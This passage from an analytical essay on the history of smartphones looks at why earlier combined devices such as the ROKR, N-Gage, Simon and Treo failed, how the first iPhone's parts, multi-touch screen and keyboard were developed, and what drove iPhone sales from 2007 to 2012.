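| LG Prada (2007) | Phone, music player, camera, web | €600 | Over 1 million in 18 months | LG made a successor in 2008 |

A combined product can disappoint for several reasons. People may not want those functions in one device, or the components may be too weak. The product may lack complements, which are things outside it that make it more valuable, such as a data network or other companies' apps. Or the company may have good enough components and complements but use them badly. Comparing the product with others can help show which reason applies. If a rival sold something better at the same time and price, weak components probably weren't the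 reason. If a similar combination succeeded years later, the basic idea was probably sound.

The ROKR is the clearest case of poor execution. Apple unveiled the iPod nano on the day the ROKR launched, and the nano cost about the same, was much smaller and held ten times as many songs. The iTunes software and store already existed. *Moto's ROKR is a STINKR* (Lewis, 2005) found that the ROKR's 100-song limit apparently remained even with a larger memory card, so the limit wasn't simply due to a lack of storage. Lin believed that Apple had insisted on it to protect iPod sales, though Apple didn't comment at the time. We can't tell how well a ROKR without the limit would have sold.

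Nokia also executed the N-Gage badly, making it harder to change games than it was on Nintendo's handheld consoles. It is less clear whether the idea itself was bad. Techdirt's *Nokia Basically Shutters The N-Gage* (2005) attributes the failure to pricing, sales channels and a weak developer community, but adds that perhaps few people wanted such a device. Nokia fixed some of the first model's faults in a later version and still missed its target, but by then people were already mocking the product. Nokia later built games into its ordinary phones, which suggests it still believed in games on phones but had lost faith in a phone designed around them.

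Weak components and missing complements are both plausible explanations for the Simon's failure, and we can't tell from the evidence which was responsible. A better battery would have made it a more practical phone, but it still couldn't have loaded a map. Motorola's Envoy, a handheld communicator from the same period, did connect to a wireless data network, and it failed too. Its failure doesn't settle the question, because it cost $1,500 and its data fees could exceed $400 a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. Connelly also allows that there may have been little demand. The later success of smartphones is some evidence against this, but those phones did far more than send faxes and dial into an office email server.

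The Treo and the Prada look like failures mainly beside the iPhone. Android Authority's *The LG Prada was the first capacitive touchscreen phone, not the iPhone* (2020) blames the Prada's American price of $849 and its software, which resembled an ordinary phone's and made people type messages on a numeric keypad. But $849 was the price without a contract, while the iPhone's $499 required a two-year commitment, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. And according to Mobile Phone Museum, people at the time considered the Prada very easy to use. Its software, price and distribution all differed from the iPhone's, so we can't tell from its sales which mattered most.

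### What this does to premise 3

Every product in the table combined several functions, so combining them can't explain why one had 18 million subscribers and another had 50,000 buyers. The Treo is the hardest case to reconcile with premise 3, because it offered a phone, media and the internet in one pocket-sized device for years and remained a niche product. If merging and shrinking familiar functions were enough, the Treo should have succeeded as the iPhone did.

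These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often combined devices fail. Merging devices may still have been necessary for the iPhone's success. The cases also don't show that a combined device is likely to fail, although the marketing consultant Al Ries used such failures in 2007 to predict that the iPhone would fail too.

The i-mate JAM, a pocket computer and phone from 2004, had a similar shape and similar types of features to the iPhone. Fogg (2017) compares the two in *How Apple defined the smartphone, and why healthcare innovators should care* and argues that Apple won because it built a business around apps. But the App Store opened a year after the iPhone went on sale, so it can't explain why people bought the phone in that first year. Palm's operating system also had about 30,000 applications at its height, mostly for business, according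 to Invention & Technology's *Killer Apps* (2009). If apps made the difference, it must have been because of what kind they were, how many there were or how easy they were to get.

### The "good enough" reply

A better defense of premise 3 is that a combination only counts if it performs each function well enough. People who carry two devices will give one up if a merged device does its job acceptably, but a phone with a bad music player doesn't replace an iPod. On this view, the ROKR didn't merge the two products, because anyone with a large music collection still needed a separate iPod.

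In his review, Lewis suggested that Motorola and Apple could have made a better music phone by gluing an iPod nano to the back of a RAZR. The result would have been thicker and no more integrated, but both halves would have worked. According to FierceWireless, the Nintendo designer Shigeru Miyamoto made a similar point about games by pulling out a $99 Game Boy Micro that played them far better than a $900 phone.

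If "well enough" means "well enough to sell", the reply is true by definition. To avoid this, one has to judge quality before knowing the sales, for example by comparing each function with the dedicated product it's supposed to replace. The ROKR fails that test on its song limit alone. McCracken listed the Simon's faults two months after its launch, and Lewis reviewed the ROKR within a month of its release, so these judgements weren't just hindsight.

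Taken literally, though, the reply fails for the iPhone. Unlike the first iPhone's camera, the Prada's had a flash and could record video, and Curwen listed enough weaknesses in Apple's phone to ruin the reputation of a "normal" manufacturer. So the defender has to say that only some functions need to be good, and specify in advance which ones.

The standard also depends on what the buyer already has. A small page of text on an i-mode phone was a poor substitute for the web on a PC, but many of DoCoMo's customers had never used the web on a PC, so the page only had to be better than nothing. An American with broadband at home would have judged the same page more harshly.

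This revised version is plausible, but it relies more on quality than on merging. Merging gives people a reason to carry one device instead of two, but whether they do depends on how well the important functions work. The Treo is still hard to explain this way, because its functions were evidently good enough for the people who bought millions of them. Those buyers may have been easier to satisfy. An office worker who depended on email might put up with tiny keys and long menus that someone who mainly wanted calls and music would not.

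## How the first iPhone was built: existing parts and new work

Motorola and Palm could buy many of the same parts as Apple in 2006. If the iPhone did its important jobs better than their phones, the parts alone probably weren't the reason. Within hours of Jobs's talk, a reviewer wrote in MEX's *Apple’s new mobile experience* (2007) that there was "nothing unique in the product's specifications", since cheaper phones already had 2-megapixel cameras, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and music. He thought the phone would have to succeed through its interface, which he hadn't yet been able to try.

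### The parts and what they cost

The teardown firm iSuppli took apart several iPhones on the weekend they went on sale to identify the components and estimate what Apple paid for them. The table gives its estimates for the $599 model, from Electronics360's *Apple iPhone Teardown* (2012), and the earlier history of each part.

| Part | Supplier and estimated cost | Earlier development and use |
|---|---|---|
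| Touch sensor | Balda and TPK, $27.00 | A British radar laboratory described a capacitive touchscreen in 1965, and air traffic controllers used it |
| Cover glass | Corning, no separate estimate | Corning developed chemically strengthened glass in the 1960s and tried it in car windows |
| Processor | Samsung, $14.25 | Acorn, a British computer maker, designed the first ARM processor in the 1980s, and Apple's Newton organiser used a later one |
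| Flash memory (8 GB) | Samsung, $48.00 | Toshiba developed it in the 1980s, and cameras and music players used it |
| Battery | Samsung SDI and others, $3.96 | Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991, for camcorders |
| Motion sensor | STMicroelectronics, $2.25 | Similar sensors triggered car airbags in the 1990s and tracked the controller of Nintendo's Wii in 2006 |
| Camera | Probably Altus, $8.75 | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed this type of image sensor in the 1990s, and many phones had one |
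| Cellular radio | Infineon, $13.70 for two chips | European engineers developed the GSM phone standard in the 1980s |
| Operating system | Apple, not costed | Apple's Mac system drew on university research at Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon |
| Browser engine | Apple, not costed | Volunteers wrote it for Konqueror, a Linux browser, and Apple adapted it for the Mac in 2003 |

The materials come to $217.73, or $226.61 with assembly and testing. But two days earlier, iSuppli (2007) had announced a total of $265.83. Gruber (2007), who writes about Apple, was already suspicious of that figure because the firm had published almost the same one in January, when it could only guess what was inside the phone. The 15% drop in two days suggests he was right to doubt its precision. Elmer-DeWitt (2008) reports in *Early teardown* that a rival firm, Portelligent, estimated the materials at $170. The individual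 prices are therefore rough, but all these totals are less than half the phone's retail price.

Most of the parts in the first iPhone were ordinary. The Infineon radio chips were two years old, and the phone used EDGE, a data network slower than the 3G networks then spreading. The audio chip was the same one Apple used in its video iPod. Samsung supplied 30.5% of the hardware by cost, including the processor and the memory, and could have put similar chips in its own phones.

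The iPhone wasn't unusually complex either. By Electronics360's count, it had 886 components, compared with 880 in the Motorola Q, one of the phones Jobs had dismissed on stage. The phone and the iPod were still partly separate inside it. One circuit board held the radios, a second held the processor, storage and audio chips, and the two snapped together. That arrangement gives some support to the description of the iPhone as an iPod joined to a phone.

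The cover glass took more work because, although the material was old, Apple couldn't buy it ready-made. Walter Isaacson's biography of Steve Jobs describes how Jobs persuaded Corning to produce it in quantity within months. Apple announced only 11 days before the phone went on sale that its front would be glass instead of plastic.

A teardown also leaves out most of what Apple spent making the phone different. The estimates exclude software, including the operating system, as well as licensing fees, research and marketing. For example, they include the $2.25 motion sensor but not the cost of writing the software that turns the picture when the user turns the phone.

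### What changed between the Simon and the iPhone

The Simon's components were much worse than the iPhone's, as a comparison with Apple's published specifications shows:

| | Simon (1994) | iPhone (2007) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 1 MB | 128 MB | 128 times as much |
| Storage | 1 MB | 8 GB | About 8,000 times as much |
| Weight | 18 ounces | 4.8 ounces | About a quarter |
| Talking time | 1 hour | Up to 8 hours | 8 times as long |
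| Standby time | 8 hours | Up to 250 hours | About 31 times as long |

These improvements came mostly from the chip and battery industries, and they made new functions possible. A typical compressed song takes up about 4 MB, four times the Simon's storage, so better interface design alone could not have made the Simon a good music player.

In *The One Device* (2017), Merchant uses this kind of progress to argue that something like the iPhone was inevitable. Begley, summarizing the book, writes that Jobs was the first to sell it to a mass market. There is some good evidence for inevitability, since several companies were clearly heading towards phones with large touchscreens. In 2006 Synaptics, which makes touch sensors, and the design firm Pilotfish showed a concept phone called the Onyx, with a transparent sensor that could distinguish a finger from a cheek. LG was working on its Prada phone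 at about the same time.

But "something like the iPhone" also describes the LG Prada, which didn't have the same effect. Better components explain why nobody could have built a good iPhone in 1994, but not why Apple built a better phone than Palm or LG in 2007, when all three could buy modern components.

### How a screen finds several fingers

The touch sensor is the part for which Apple made its boldest claims. The hard part is to find several fingers without mixing them up. Apple's patented design is described by two judges of the US appeals court for patent cases, Moore and Reyna (2013), in *Apple Inc. v. International Trade Commission*, and by Apple (2012) in its brief for the same case. It works like this:

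1. One transparent layer holds conducting lines that run across the screen, and another layer holds lines that run down it. Wherever two lines cross, they can store a little electric charge between them. This ability to store charge is called capacitance.
2. The circuit sends a current through one row and measures every column.
3. A finger near a crossing draws some of the charge away, which changes the measurement there.
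4. The circuit moves on to the next row. After the last row, it has a separate reading for every crossing.

A grid of 10 rows and 15 columns gives 150 readings in 10 steps. A simpler sensor could measure each row and each column as a whole, but two fingers could produce ambiguous readings. If one finger were at row 2, column 3 and another at row 8, column 12, the sensor would detect rows 2 and 8 and columns 3 and 12. Fingers at row 2, column 12 and row 8, column 3 would give the same result.

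Software then has to match the readings to fingers. One touch covers several crossings, so the software groups neighbouring readings and fits an ellipse around each group. It uses the ellipse's size and shape to help distinguish a fingertip from a palm, and it can track each ellipse's movement.

### Multi-touch before Apple

Researchers had been working on multi-touch for more than 20 years before the iPhone. *Multi-Touch Systems that I Have Known and Loved* (Buxton, 2007) is a history of the field by Bill Buxton, who worked on some of the early systems at the University of Toronto. The earliest system it lists that was designed for people to control a computer comes from a 1982 thesis by Nimish Mehta. Mehta pointed a camera at the back of a frosted glass panel, and fingers pressing on the front appeared as dark spots. By 1983 Myron Krueger was using a camera to track people's hands, and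 his system let them pinch to change the size of an object on a screen.

In 1984, Bob Boie at Bell Labs built a transparent capacitive sensor over a computer monitor and could move graphics with his fingers. Buxton thought it was so far ahead of his own group's hardware that the group stopped building sensors and concentrated on software. He expected to get access to Boie's screen, but never did. In 2002, Jun Rekimoto at Sony described SmartSkin, a table with a grid of copper wires that located hands and fingers. In 2004, a French company, Jazz Mutant, showed a transparent multi-touch screen for controlling music, which it also sold.

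The most direct link to the iPhone is FingerWorks, a small company in Delaware. It grew out of Wayne Westerman's 1999 doctoral thesis at the University of Delaware, which John Elias supervised. Westerman had carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful condition of the hand and wrist, and wanted a keyboard that needed almost no force. FingerWorks sold flat pads that recognised typing and gestures. One of them, the iGesture Pad, cost $179 in 2003, according to Buxton's *iGesture Pad*. The company had sold about 1,500 devices when Jeff White, who became its chief executive, first met its sales head.

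White told the news site Technical.ly that Apple first wanted to license the technology for its laptop trackpads. As more people inside Apple saw it, the company decided it wanted the technology for a phone and offered to buy FingerWorks instead. The process took about eight months. Apple completed the purchase in early 2005, and Westerman and Elias joined as engineers.

The title of a later University of Delaware article, *The iPhone's touch technology was born in a UD lab*, is only partly right. FingerWorks had worked out how to interpret many touches at once, but its pads were opaque, and according to Apple, it had never put a sensor over a screen. Apple's own team had started work on a transparent sensor in 2003 and applied for a patent in May 2004, before Apple bought FingerWorks.

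By Apple's account, that team had two main problems to solve. Copper wires would block the picture, so the engineers used indium tin oxide, a transparent material that conducts electricity at least 100 times less well. The signal was already weak with copper and became much harder to detect, so they measured the charge that reached the end of each line instead of the voltage. The second problem was that people could see the pattern of lines when the screen was lit. The engineers filled the gaps with unconnected pads of the same material so the whole layer looked uniform.

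In its brief, written to defend a patent, Apple claimed that nobody had previously made a transparent screen that accurately detected several touches anywhere on its surface. That claim goes too far, because Boie's screen and Jazz Mutant's at least come close to that description. Apple may have a better case for having made the first thin, accurate sensor that a manufacturer could put in millions of phones.

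The court also rejected much of Apple's claim. An earlier patent already described a transparent grid that could detect more than one finger. *In Smartphone Battle Between Apple and Motorola* (Berkowitz, 2013) identifies its owner as the Israeli company N-trig. Apple argued that N-trig's method was too slow, but the majority answered that Apple's patent didn't specify any speed and that the two scanning methods were very similar. It held seven of Apple's claims invalid. Moore and Reyna disagreed about this because Reyna thought N-trig's first application mentioned multi-touch only as a goal. An eighth claim, which required the sensor to produce an image made up of pixels, survived for the moment. The court told the trade commission to reconsider whether that claim was obvious, this time considering evidence such as the iPhone's success.

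It seems fair to say, as Buxton does, that his group, Bell Labs and Apple each built on earlier work, so none of them invented the iPhone's multi-touch screen. Apple bought part of the technology and solved some difficult engineering problems to make it fit a phone.

### Who paid for the early research

In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato argues that Apple owed much of its success to public money. She traces a dozen technologies in the iPod, iPhone and iPad to research that governments funded, often for military purposes. These technologies include microprocessors, lithium batteries, liquid-crystal displays, cellular networks and the internet. She also cites FingerWorks, because the US government supported Westerman's research. She concludes that taxpayers took many of the early risks while Apple kept most of the profit.

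The history of the components partly supports her claim. A government laboratory developed the capacitive touchscreen, and NASA engineers developed the camera's type of sensor. But Toshiba developed flash memory, and Boie and Rekimoto worked in corporate laboratories. Apple added two of her best-known examples only after the first iPhone, satellite positioning in 2008 and the voice assistant Siri in 2011.

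Alberto Mingardi criticised Mazzucato's account in 2015, and he and the economist Deirdre McCloskey expanded on this in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They object that funding research that later proves useful is very different from planning a product. The agencies that paid for early displays and networks weren't trying to make a phone. Critics also argue that companies might have done some of the research anyway. Mazzucato can reply that companies often avoid research that takes decades to pay off. Buxton's history gives her some support, since he estimates that an idea like multi-touch typically takes 20 to 30 years to catch on.

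This dispute is mainly about who deserves the credit and the money. Both sides agree that the technologies existed before Apple used them, which is enough to support premise 1. Publicly funded research also can't explain Apple's advantage over Nokia or Palm, because those companies could use the results too.

### The keyboard

Apple couldn't buy a good on-screen keyboard. Ken Kocienda, one of the engineers who built the iPhone's keyboard, explains why it was so hard in the podcast interview *Inside Apple Software Design* (Chen and Kocienda, 2019). Jobs had ruled out plastic keys so that each application could use the whole screen. But fitting a full set of letters on such a small screen makes each key smaller than a fingertip. The finger hides the key, and users can't feel its edges on glass. Kocienda's colleagues became noticeably anxious whenever they had to hit something smaller than a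 finger.

By the autumn of 2005, the keyboard was so far behind the rest of the software that the manager called the engineers, about 20 people, into the hallway. He told them to stop working on the calendar, the browser and everything else. "Starting from now, you're all keyboard engineers," he said, as Kocienda remembers it. Jobs announced the phone less than a year and a half later.

The engineers built competing demonstrations and tried them on one another. Some put several letters on each large key. Kocienda worked on a version that used a dictionary to guess what the user meant, and the final keyboard relied on this kind of correction. For example, if someone types "gello", the software can look for words that differ by a nearby key. G is next to H, and "hello" is a common word, so the software changes "gello" to "hello". This lets the user type fairly quickly without hitting every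 key accurately.

Correcting typing errors with software wasn't a new idea. An earlier patent by Robinson, which Samsung later used in court, described automatic correction for small keyboards. Kocienda asked Apple's experts on Japanese text entry for help, though he couldn't tell them what he was working on. Their ideas helped in a general way, but his problem was too different for him to reuse their solutions.

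According to Buxton, for about a year iPhone users couldn't hold down the shift key with one finger while typing a letter with another, even though the screen could detect both. He also lists drawbacks of removing physical keys. Most touchscreen devices need both hands and both eyes, and users may not be able to see the controls in bright sunlight. Apple accepted these drawbacks in return for a screen that could change to suit each task.

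### Fitting a Mac into a phone

Apple reused a lot of its desktop software. Kocienda says Apple planned to bring over as much of the Mac's system as possible, including its kernel (the core that manages the hardware), networking software and basic graphics. The Conversation traces the phone's software and interface idea to the iPod instead. That may be true of the general idea, but Kocienda's account of the code is more reliable because he worked on the software.

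The browser has a similar history. When Kocienda and Don Melton started on a browser for the Mac in 2001, they were a team of two and needed existing code to build on. They chose Konqueror's because it was a tenth the size of the code behind Netscape's browser. They then tested every change to make sure it didn't make web pages load more slowly. Kocienda's first job on the iPhone was to shrink this browser to run on a phone.

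The engineers couldn't reuse the part of the Mac system that handles windows, menus and the mouse, because a finger is less precise than a mouse pointer and can't hover over a button. Instead, a team that started with six or eight software engineers wrote a new layer for touch, which became UIKit, the set of tools for building iPhone applications.

This layer made objects on the screen follow the user's fingers. The calculation behind pinching is simple. If two fingers start 2 centimetres apart and spread to 4, the picture should double in size, and the point between the fingers should stay where it is. Making this feel natural is harder, because the software has to redraw the picture continually with hardly any delay. If a finger moves at 10 centimetres a second and the screen is a tenth of a second late, the picture trails 1 centimetre behind the finger.

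Most of the iPhone's gestures were old. Krueger had used the pinch, and Portfolio Wall, a digital pinboard from 1999, let people flick from one picture to the next. Apple's designers added details of their own, such as making a list bounce when the user reaches the end, so the phone doesn't seem frozen. In 2012, a jury found that Samsung had infringed Apple's patent on this effect.

### The battery and the lock screen

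The battery limited the rest of the design. Electronics360 lists a cell of 1,170 milliamp-hours at 3.7 volts, which stores about 4.3 watt-hours. The phone could use only about half a watt on average to reach the eight hours of talk time Apple promised, and about 0.017 watts to last 250 hours on standby. Jobs later said Apple left out 3G partly because its chips would have drained the battery too quickly.

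Limited battery power also changed the interface. Greg Christie, who managed the interface designers, testified in Apple's lawsuit against Samsung that the team had wanted the screen to stay on all the time but couldn't make this work with the power available. "We had to resort to a power button," he said, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Spent Years Designing iPhone for 'Normal People'*.

The designers also worried that, in a pocket, the glass might touch the owner's leg and make a call or delete an email. They needed a way to lock the phone and an obvious way to unlock it. Christie's explanation, in the Federal Circuit's *Apple Inc. v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2016), was that a customer might pick up the phone in a shop, fail to unlock it and decide not to buy it. But owners would unlock their phones many times a day, so an instruction that was too prominent would soon annoy them.

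The solution was a picture of a slider that moved with the finger, with a cue showing which way to push it. This was the first thing a new user saw, and in Norman's terms it was a signifier, showing what to do on a piece of glass that otherwise gave no indication.

### What the courts treated as new

Apple v. Samsung is useful because each side had a strong reason to find evidence about which features were new. The jury awarded Apple almost $120 million for three patents. A smaller panel of the appeals court overturned that result, but the full court restored it in 2016.

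Most of the patent damages awarded to Apple had little to do with the touchscreen. Chisum (2016), in *Apple v. Samsung (En Banc October 7, 2016)*, lists about $98.7 million for software that finds phone numbers and addresses in text and links them to actions. Apple had applied for that patent in 1996, more than a decade before the iPhone. Another $17.9 million or so was for a patent on showing and accepting spelling corrections, and about $3 million was for slide to unlock.

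Samsung argued that slide to unlock merely combined two older ideas. The Neonode N1, a Swedish phone that went on sale in 2004, already unlocked with a swipe to the right, but it had no image that moved with the finger. A short paper by Plaisant had described a slider for wall-mounted touchscreens that controlled things like heating. In the paper's test of six kinds of switch, 15 students ranked the slider fifth. Apple agreed that the phone and the paper together contained every element of its patent claim. The companies disagreed over whether a skilled designer would have had a reason to combine them.

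The majority thought a reasonable jury could say no. Plaisant's users hadn't liked the slider much, and accidental pocket dialing wasn't a problem for a screen mounted on a wall. Apple also had a survey in which customers preferred devices with the feature, and internal Samsung documents in which staff recommended copying it. Three judges dissented. Judge Dyk called the advance trivial because the only new element was the image that accompanied the swipe. He noted that courts in England, the Netherlands and Germany had held the corresponding patents invalid.

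The dissenters have the better argument about how much Apple added. The majority asked only whether the jury had enough evidence for its findings, without deciding for itself whether the feature was a major invention, and Samsung had to prove its case to a high standard. Apple's survey compared devices that had a slide-to-unlock feature with devices that didn't, so it couldn't show how much value the moving image added to Neonode's plain swipe.

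The spelling patent is even weaker evidence about the first iPhone. It covered one way to display a suggested word and let the user accept or reject it, not the method Kocienda developed for guessing the word. Samsung's expert also testified that the iPhone didn't use the patented display. So the verdict supports Apple's claim to some specific interface features, but it doesn't establish that Apple invented error correction or touchscreen phones.

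### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1, that the parts of the iPhone already existed, is mostly true of the hardware. Apple bought the memory, radio chips, camera and motion sensor in much the same form as any other manufacturer could. The premise is less accurate for the touch sensor, glass, operating system and browser engine, which existed but needed a lot of adaptation. It's false for the touch software, unless one counts the idea of a gesture or a dictionary as a "part".

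"Recombination" describes the iPhone accurately, but it also describes the Motorola Q, which combined a phone, email, a camera and a music player with nearly the same number of components. The two differed in how their parts depended on one another. In the iPhone, each decision about one part created work on another. Apple removed the keys, so the screen had to do their job and the software had to correct typing errors. The screen used too much power to stay on, so it needed a button, and a touch surface in a pocket needed a lock.

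This is close to what Henderson and Clark meant by architectural innovation, and their term fits the iPhone better. The fit is imperfect because typing on a software keyboard that corrects errors arguably changes a core design concept. But the Simon had already replaced keys with software, and others had used software to correct typing, so this change was partly a new link between existing ideas. The iPhone was mainly an architectural innovation, with some invention in the touch sensor and the software.

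## Why people bought the iPhone between 2007 and 2012

Apple sold more iPhones between July and September 2008 than in all the previous quarters combined. The phone still merged the same three functions and looked much the same, but that summer Apple changed its price, the network it used, the software people could add to it and the number of countries where it was sold. Checking what changed before each rise in sales rules out some explanations, but too much changed at once to separate them all.

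### How sales grew

The iPhone went on sale in the United States on June 29, 2007, at $499 with 4 GB of storage or $599 with 8 GB. In September Apple cut the 8 GB model to $399 and dropped the smaller one. In July 2008 it introduced the iPhone 3G, which used faster networks and started at $199 with a two-year contract.

The table's sales figures for both June quarters come from Apple (2008), and those for both September quarters come from an Apple release that iClarified reprinted. The two rounded figures are calculated from the yearly total in Apple's annual report for fiscal 2008 and the 3.7 million phones Apple had sold by the end of 2007.

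| Quarter | iPhones sold | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2007 | 270,000 | American launch, two days before the quarter ended |
| July to September 2007 | 1,119,000 | Price cut to $399 in September |
| October to December 2007 | About 2.3 million | Christmas and the first European launches |
| January to March 2008 | About 1.7 million | No change in the basic price |
| April to June 2008 | 717,000 | Apple announced the iPhone 3G in June |
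| July to September 2008 | 6,892,000 | iPhone 3G, $199 price, App Store, many more countries |

iPhone sales roughly doubled in the quarter after the first price cut, but the cut probably explains only part of the increase, because that quarter included Christmas and sales fell again in early 2008 at the same price. Spring 2008 is also a misleading baseline, because Apple was running out of the old model and many people were waiting for the new one. Sales in the next quarter were almost ten times as high, but only about three times as high as in the best earlier quarter.

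Wider distribution must explain a lot of that jump. Apple sold the first iPhone in only six countries, and the 3G model went on sale in 21 markets on July 11 (Fortt, 2008, *How the iPhone 3G is changing the wireless game*). By October, Apple had more than 30,000 points of sale worldwide and had already passed Jobs's target of 10 million phones for 2008 (MacRumors, 2008, *Apple Reports $1.14 Billion Profit for Q4 2008*). AT&T, the only American carrier with the iPhone, activated about 2.4 million that quarter, so most of the 6.9 million went to other countries or were still in shops.

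The new price also didn't lower the total cost of owning an iPhone. Buyers of the first iPhone paid for the phone themselves, and AT&T gave Apple a share of their monthly bills. With the 3G model, AT&T paid part of the phone's price (a carrier subsidy) and recovered the money through the contract. Its cheapest iPhone plan rose from about $60 to $70 a month, so over two years a customer saved $200 on the phone but paid about $240 more for service. If the new price attracted buyers, it was because they cared more about the upfront price than the total, or couldn't easily pay $399 at once.

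According to Apple's later annual reports, the company sold 20.7 million iPhones in the fiscal year ending in September 2009, 40.0 million in fiscal 2010, 72.3 million in 2011 and 125.0 million in 2012. Apple started selling an older model for $99 with a contract in 2009, and Verizon became the second large American carrier to sell the iPhone in February 2011. Sales had already nearly doubled in fiscal 2010, so the addition of Verizon can't be the main reason for the growth.

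### West and Mace on the ordinary web

Joel West, a management professor, and Michael Mace, a consultant who had worked for both Apple and Palm, argue in *Browsing as the killer app* (2010) that the iPhone succeeded because it brought the ordinary web to a phone. This explanation is more specific than saying that the iPhone merged existing technologies.

Since the 1990s, phone companies had been trying to build a separate "mobile internet" with its own pages and services. Few companies would make pages for phones that few people owned, and without those pages people had little reason to buy the phones. Apple avoided this problem by making a phone that could load pages written for computers. The iPhone's most important complement, the web, already existed, and website owners didn't have to do anything to support it.

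AT&T's contract also helped. It required every iPhone customer to buy a data plan, which cost $30 a month by 2010, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the iPhone Won* (2010). Once customers had paid for the plan, looking up a restaurant cost nothing extra, whereas people with limited plans had to watch their usage.

According to West's own account, *Summarizing the iPhone transformation* (Open IT Strategies, 2010), he and Mace had presented early versions of this explanation at conferences before the iPhone went on sale, so they didn't invent it to fit the sales. But they revised the argument considerably over the next three years, and by then they knew how well the phone had sold.

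Their main evidence is that iPhone owners used the web far more than other phone owners did. Several sources support this:

- The research firm M:Metrics surveyed more than 31,000 American phone users in early 2008. About 85% of iPhone owners had used the browser for news or information, compared with 58% of all smartphone owners, and 59% had searched the web, compared with 37%, according to iTWire's *iPhone web use booming* (2008).
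- In the same survey, 36% of iPhone owners had used Google Maps, compared with 2.6% of all mobile subscribers, as *M:Metrics Report* (2008) notes.
- A Google manager said that iPhones produced up to 50 times as many web searches as ordinary phones, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Sees “Watershed Moment” For Mobile Usage*.
- In January 2009, Apple's system accounted for 51% of the American smartphone traffic measured by AdMob, an advertising company. BlackBerry had 19%, according to Elmer-DeWitt (2009), in *iPhone now represents 51% of U.S. smartphone traffic*.

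iPhone owners also seemed to use the web for more kinds of things. Google's *The bar-bet phenomenon* (2009) describes a measure of how many different topics each person searched for. Users of ordinary phones searched for a narrower range of topics than people at computers, as one might expect from a small screen and keypad. But iPhone users searched for a wider range than people at computers did.

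iPhone owners clearly used the browser a lot, but it is less clear that they bought the phone for it. The first buyers could afford an expensive phone, probably liked the web more than average, and had already paid for data. The iPhone's browser also had its own Google search box, which would have raised the number of searches. M:Metrics found that iPhone owners were two to three times as likely as smartphone owners generally to listen to music, watch video or use social networks on their phones. For browsing, they were only about 1.5 times as likely (85% against 58%), although that ratio could not have exceeded 1.7 because 58% of smartphone owners already browsed. So the survey fits the idea that people wanted an iPod in their phone about as well as it fits West and Mace's explanation.

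Many Nokia smartphones, which ran an operating system called Symbian, could already load ordinary web pages, using a browser with the same open-source engine as Apple's. Symbian phones had 63% of the world's smartphone market when the iPhone had 2%, according to Search Engine Journal, yet at Christmas 2007 iPhones briefly sent Google more traffic than any other kind of phone. This suggests that access to the ordinary web wasn't enough to make people use it often. Nokia owners had to move a pointer around the page with keys, while iPhone owners could pinch and drag the page itself.

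### What the other explanations predict

The main alternatives to West and Mace's explanation are merged functions, price, third-party apps, design and brand. Each implies that sales should have risen at a different time. Apple sold about 6.1 million iPhones in the first year, before the App Store opened (the sum of the first five quarters in the table).

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
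|---|---|---|
| Merged functions | Good sales from launch, and similar sales for earlier phones with the same functions | 6.1 million in the first year, but the Treo remained a niche product |
| The ordinary web | Good sales before the App Store, and heavy browsing | Both happened |
| Price and subsidy | A rise after each cut in the price of the phone | Sales rose after both cuts, but other things changed too |
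| Third-party apps | Poor sales until July 2008, then growth | Fairly good sales before July 2008 and much faster growth later |
| Design | Good sales from launch, and growth for rivals that copied it | Both happened, though many of the copies were also cheaper |
| Brand | A rush at launch, then slower sales | The rush happened, but later sales far exceeded it |

Timing counts most clearly against apps as the original reason people bought the iPhone, because there was no App Store in its first year. Jobs at first opposed letting other companies write apps, and the store opened with only about 500.

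Apps could still explain much of the later growth. There were about 204,000 by mid-2010, according to Pacific Standard. GSMA Intelligence's *Smartphone users spending more face time on apps than voice calls* reports that American and British smartphone users in a January 2011 study spent an average of 667 minutes a month in apps and 422 in the browser. Even if the web was the main attraction in 2007, it may not have been by 2011.

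Brand is the best explanation for the first weekend's sales. Apple sold 270,000 iPhones in two days, or 135,000 a day, compared with about 12,000 a day in the following quarter. Some of the 270,000 were probably still unsold in AT&T's shops. The people who queued had never used an iPhone, so they must have relied on Apple's reputation and what they had seen of the phone. But reputation alone is unlikely to have kept sales growing for five years, because more and more people could ask a friend whether the phone was any good.

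Fortt prefers the design explanation. He argues that customers praised how easily they could find and use the camera, browser and music player, rather than the features themselves. Aaron Levie, who ran the online storage company Box.net, told him that iPhone owners used his service as often as BlackBerry and Windows phone owners did, although there were millions more of those phones.

The design explanation is hard to separate from West and Mace's, because the touchscreen made ordinary web pages usable on a phone. The Nokia comparison suggests that people needed both the touchscreen and the web pages. "Design" is also a narrower explanation than it sounds, since the part that mattered may have been the controls for reading a large page on a small screen.

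In September 2007 Apple introduced the iPod touch, a music player with the iPhone's screen and browser but no phone. It needed no contract, but it could reach the internet only over Wi-Fi. Its share of AdMob's ad requests from Apple devices rose from 20% in September 2008 to 40% by January 2009. AdMob measured use rather than sales, but millions of people evidently wanted the screen, the browser and later the apps in a device that didn't replace their phone. The iPod touch still combined a music player with a web browser, but its popularity weakens the argument that the phone was an essential part of the combination.

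### Studies that try to isolate causes

Apple's exclusive contract with AT&T let economists study how people chose between phones and carriers. In *Pricing and Entry Incentives with Exclusive Contracts*, Sinkinson (2011) asked why Apple would sell the iPhone through a single American carrier and why AT&T would pay more than other carriers for that right. His 2016 draft of the paper uses about 573,000 responses to Nielsen's monthly surveys from November 2008 to December 2010.

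It is hard to tell how much people valued the iPhone itself, because they bought a phone and a network together. Someone with an iPhone might love the phone and hate AT&T, or the reverse. Sinkinson separated the two by comparing cities, since each carrier charged the same prices across the country but the quality of its network varied from city to city. Nielsen had driven test phones through 90 markets to record how often calls failed. If many people in a city chose AT&T despite its bad network there, they probably valued the phones it sold. He then simulated 126,000 people deciding each month whether to keep their phone and carrier or switch, and adjusted their tastes until their choices matched the surveys.

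Sinkinson estimated that a 10% rise in the price of Apple's phones would have reduced sales by only about 4% (a price elasticity of −0.4). A company trying to profit from the phone alone would charge more to customers who cared so little about its price. He concluded that the price was artificially low to attract people to two-year service contracts.

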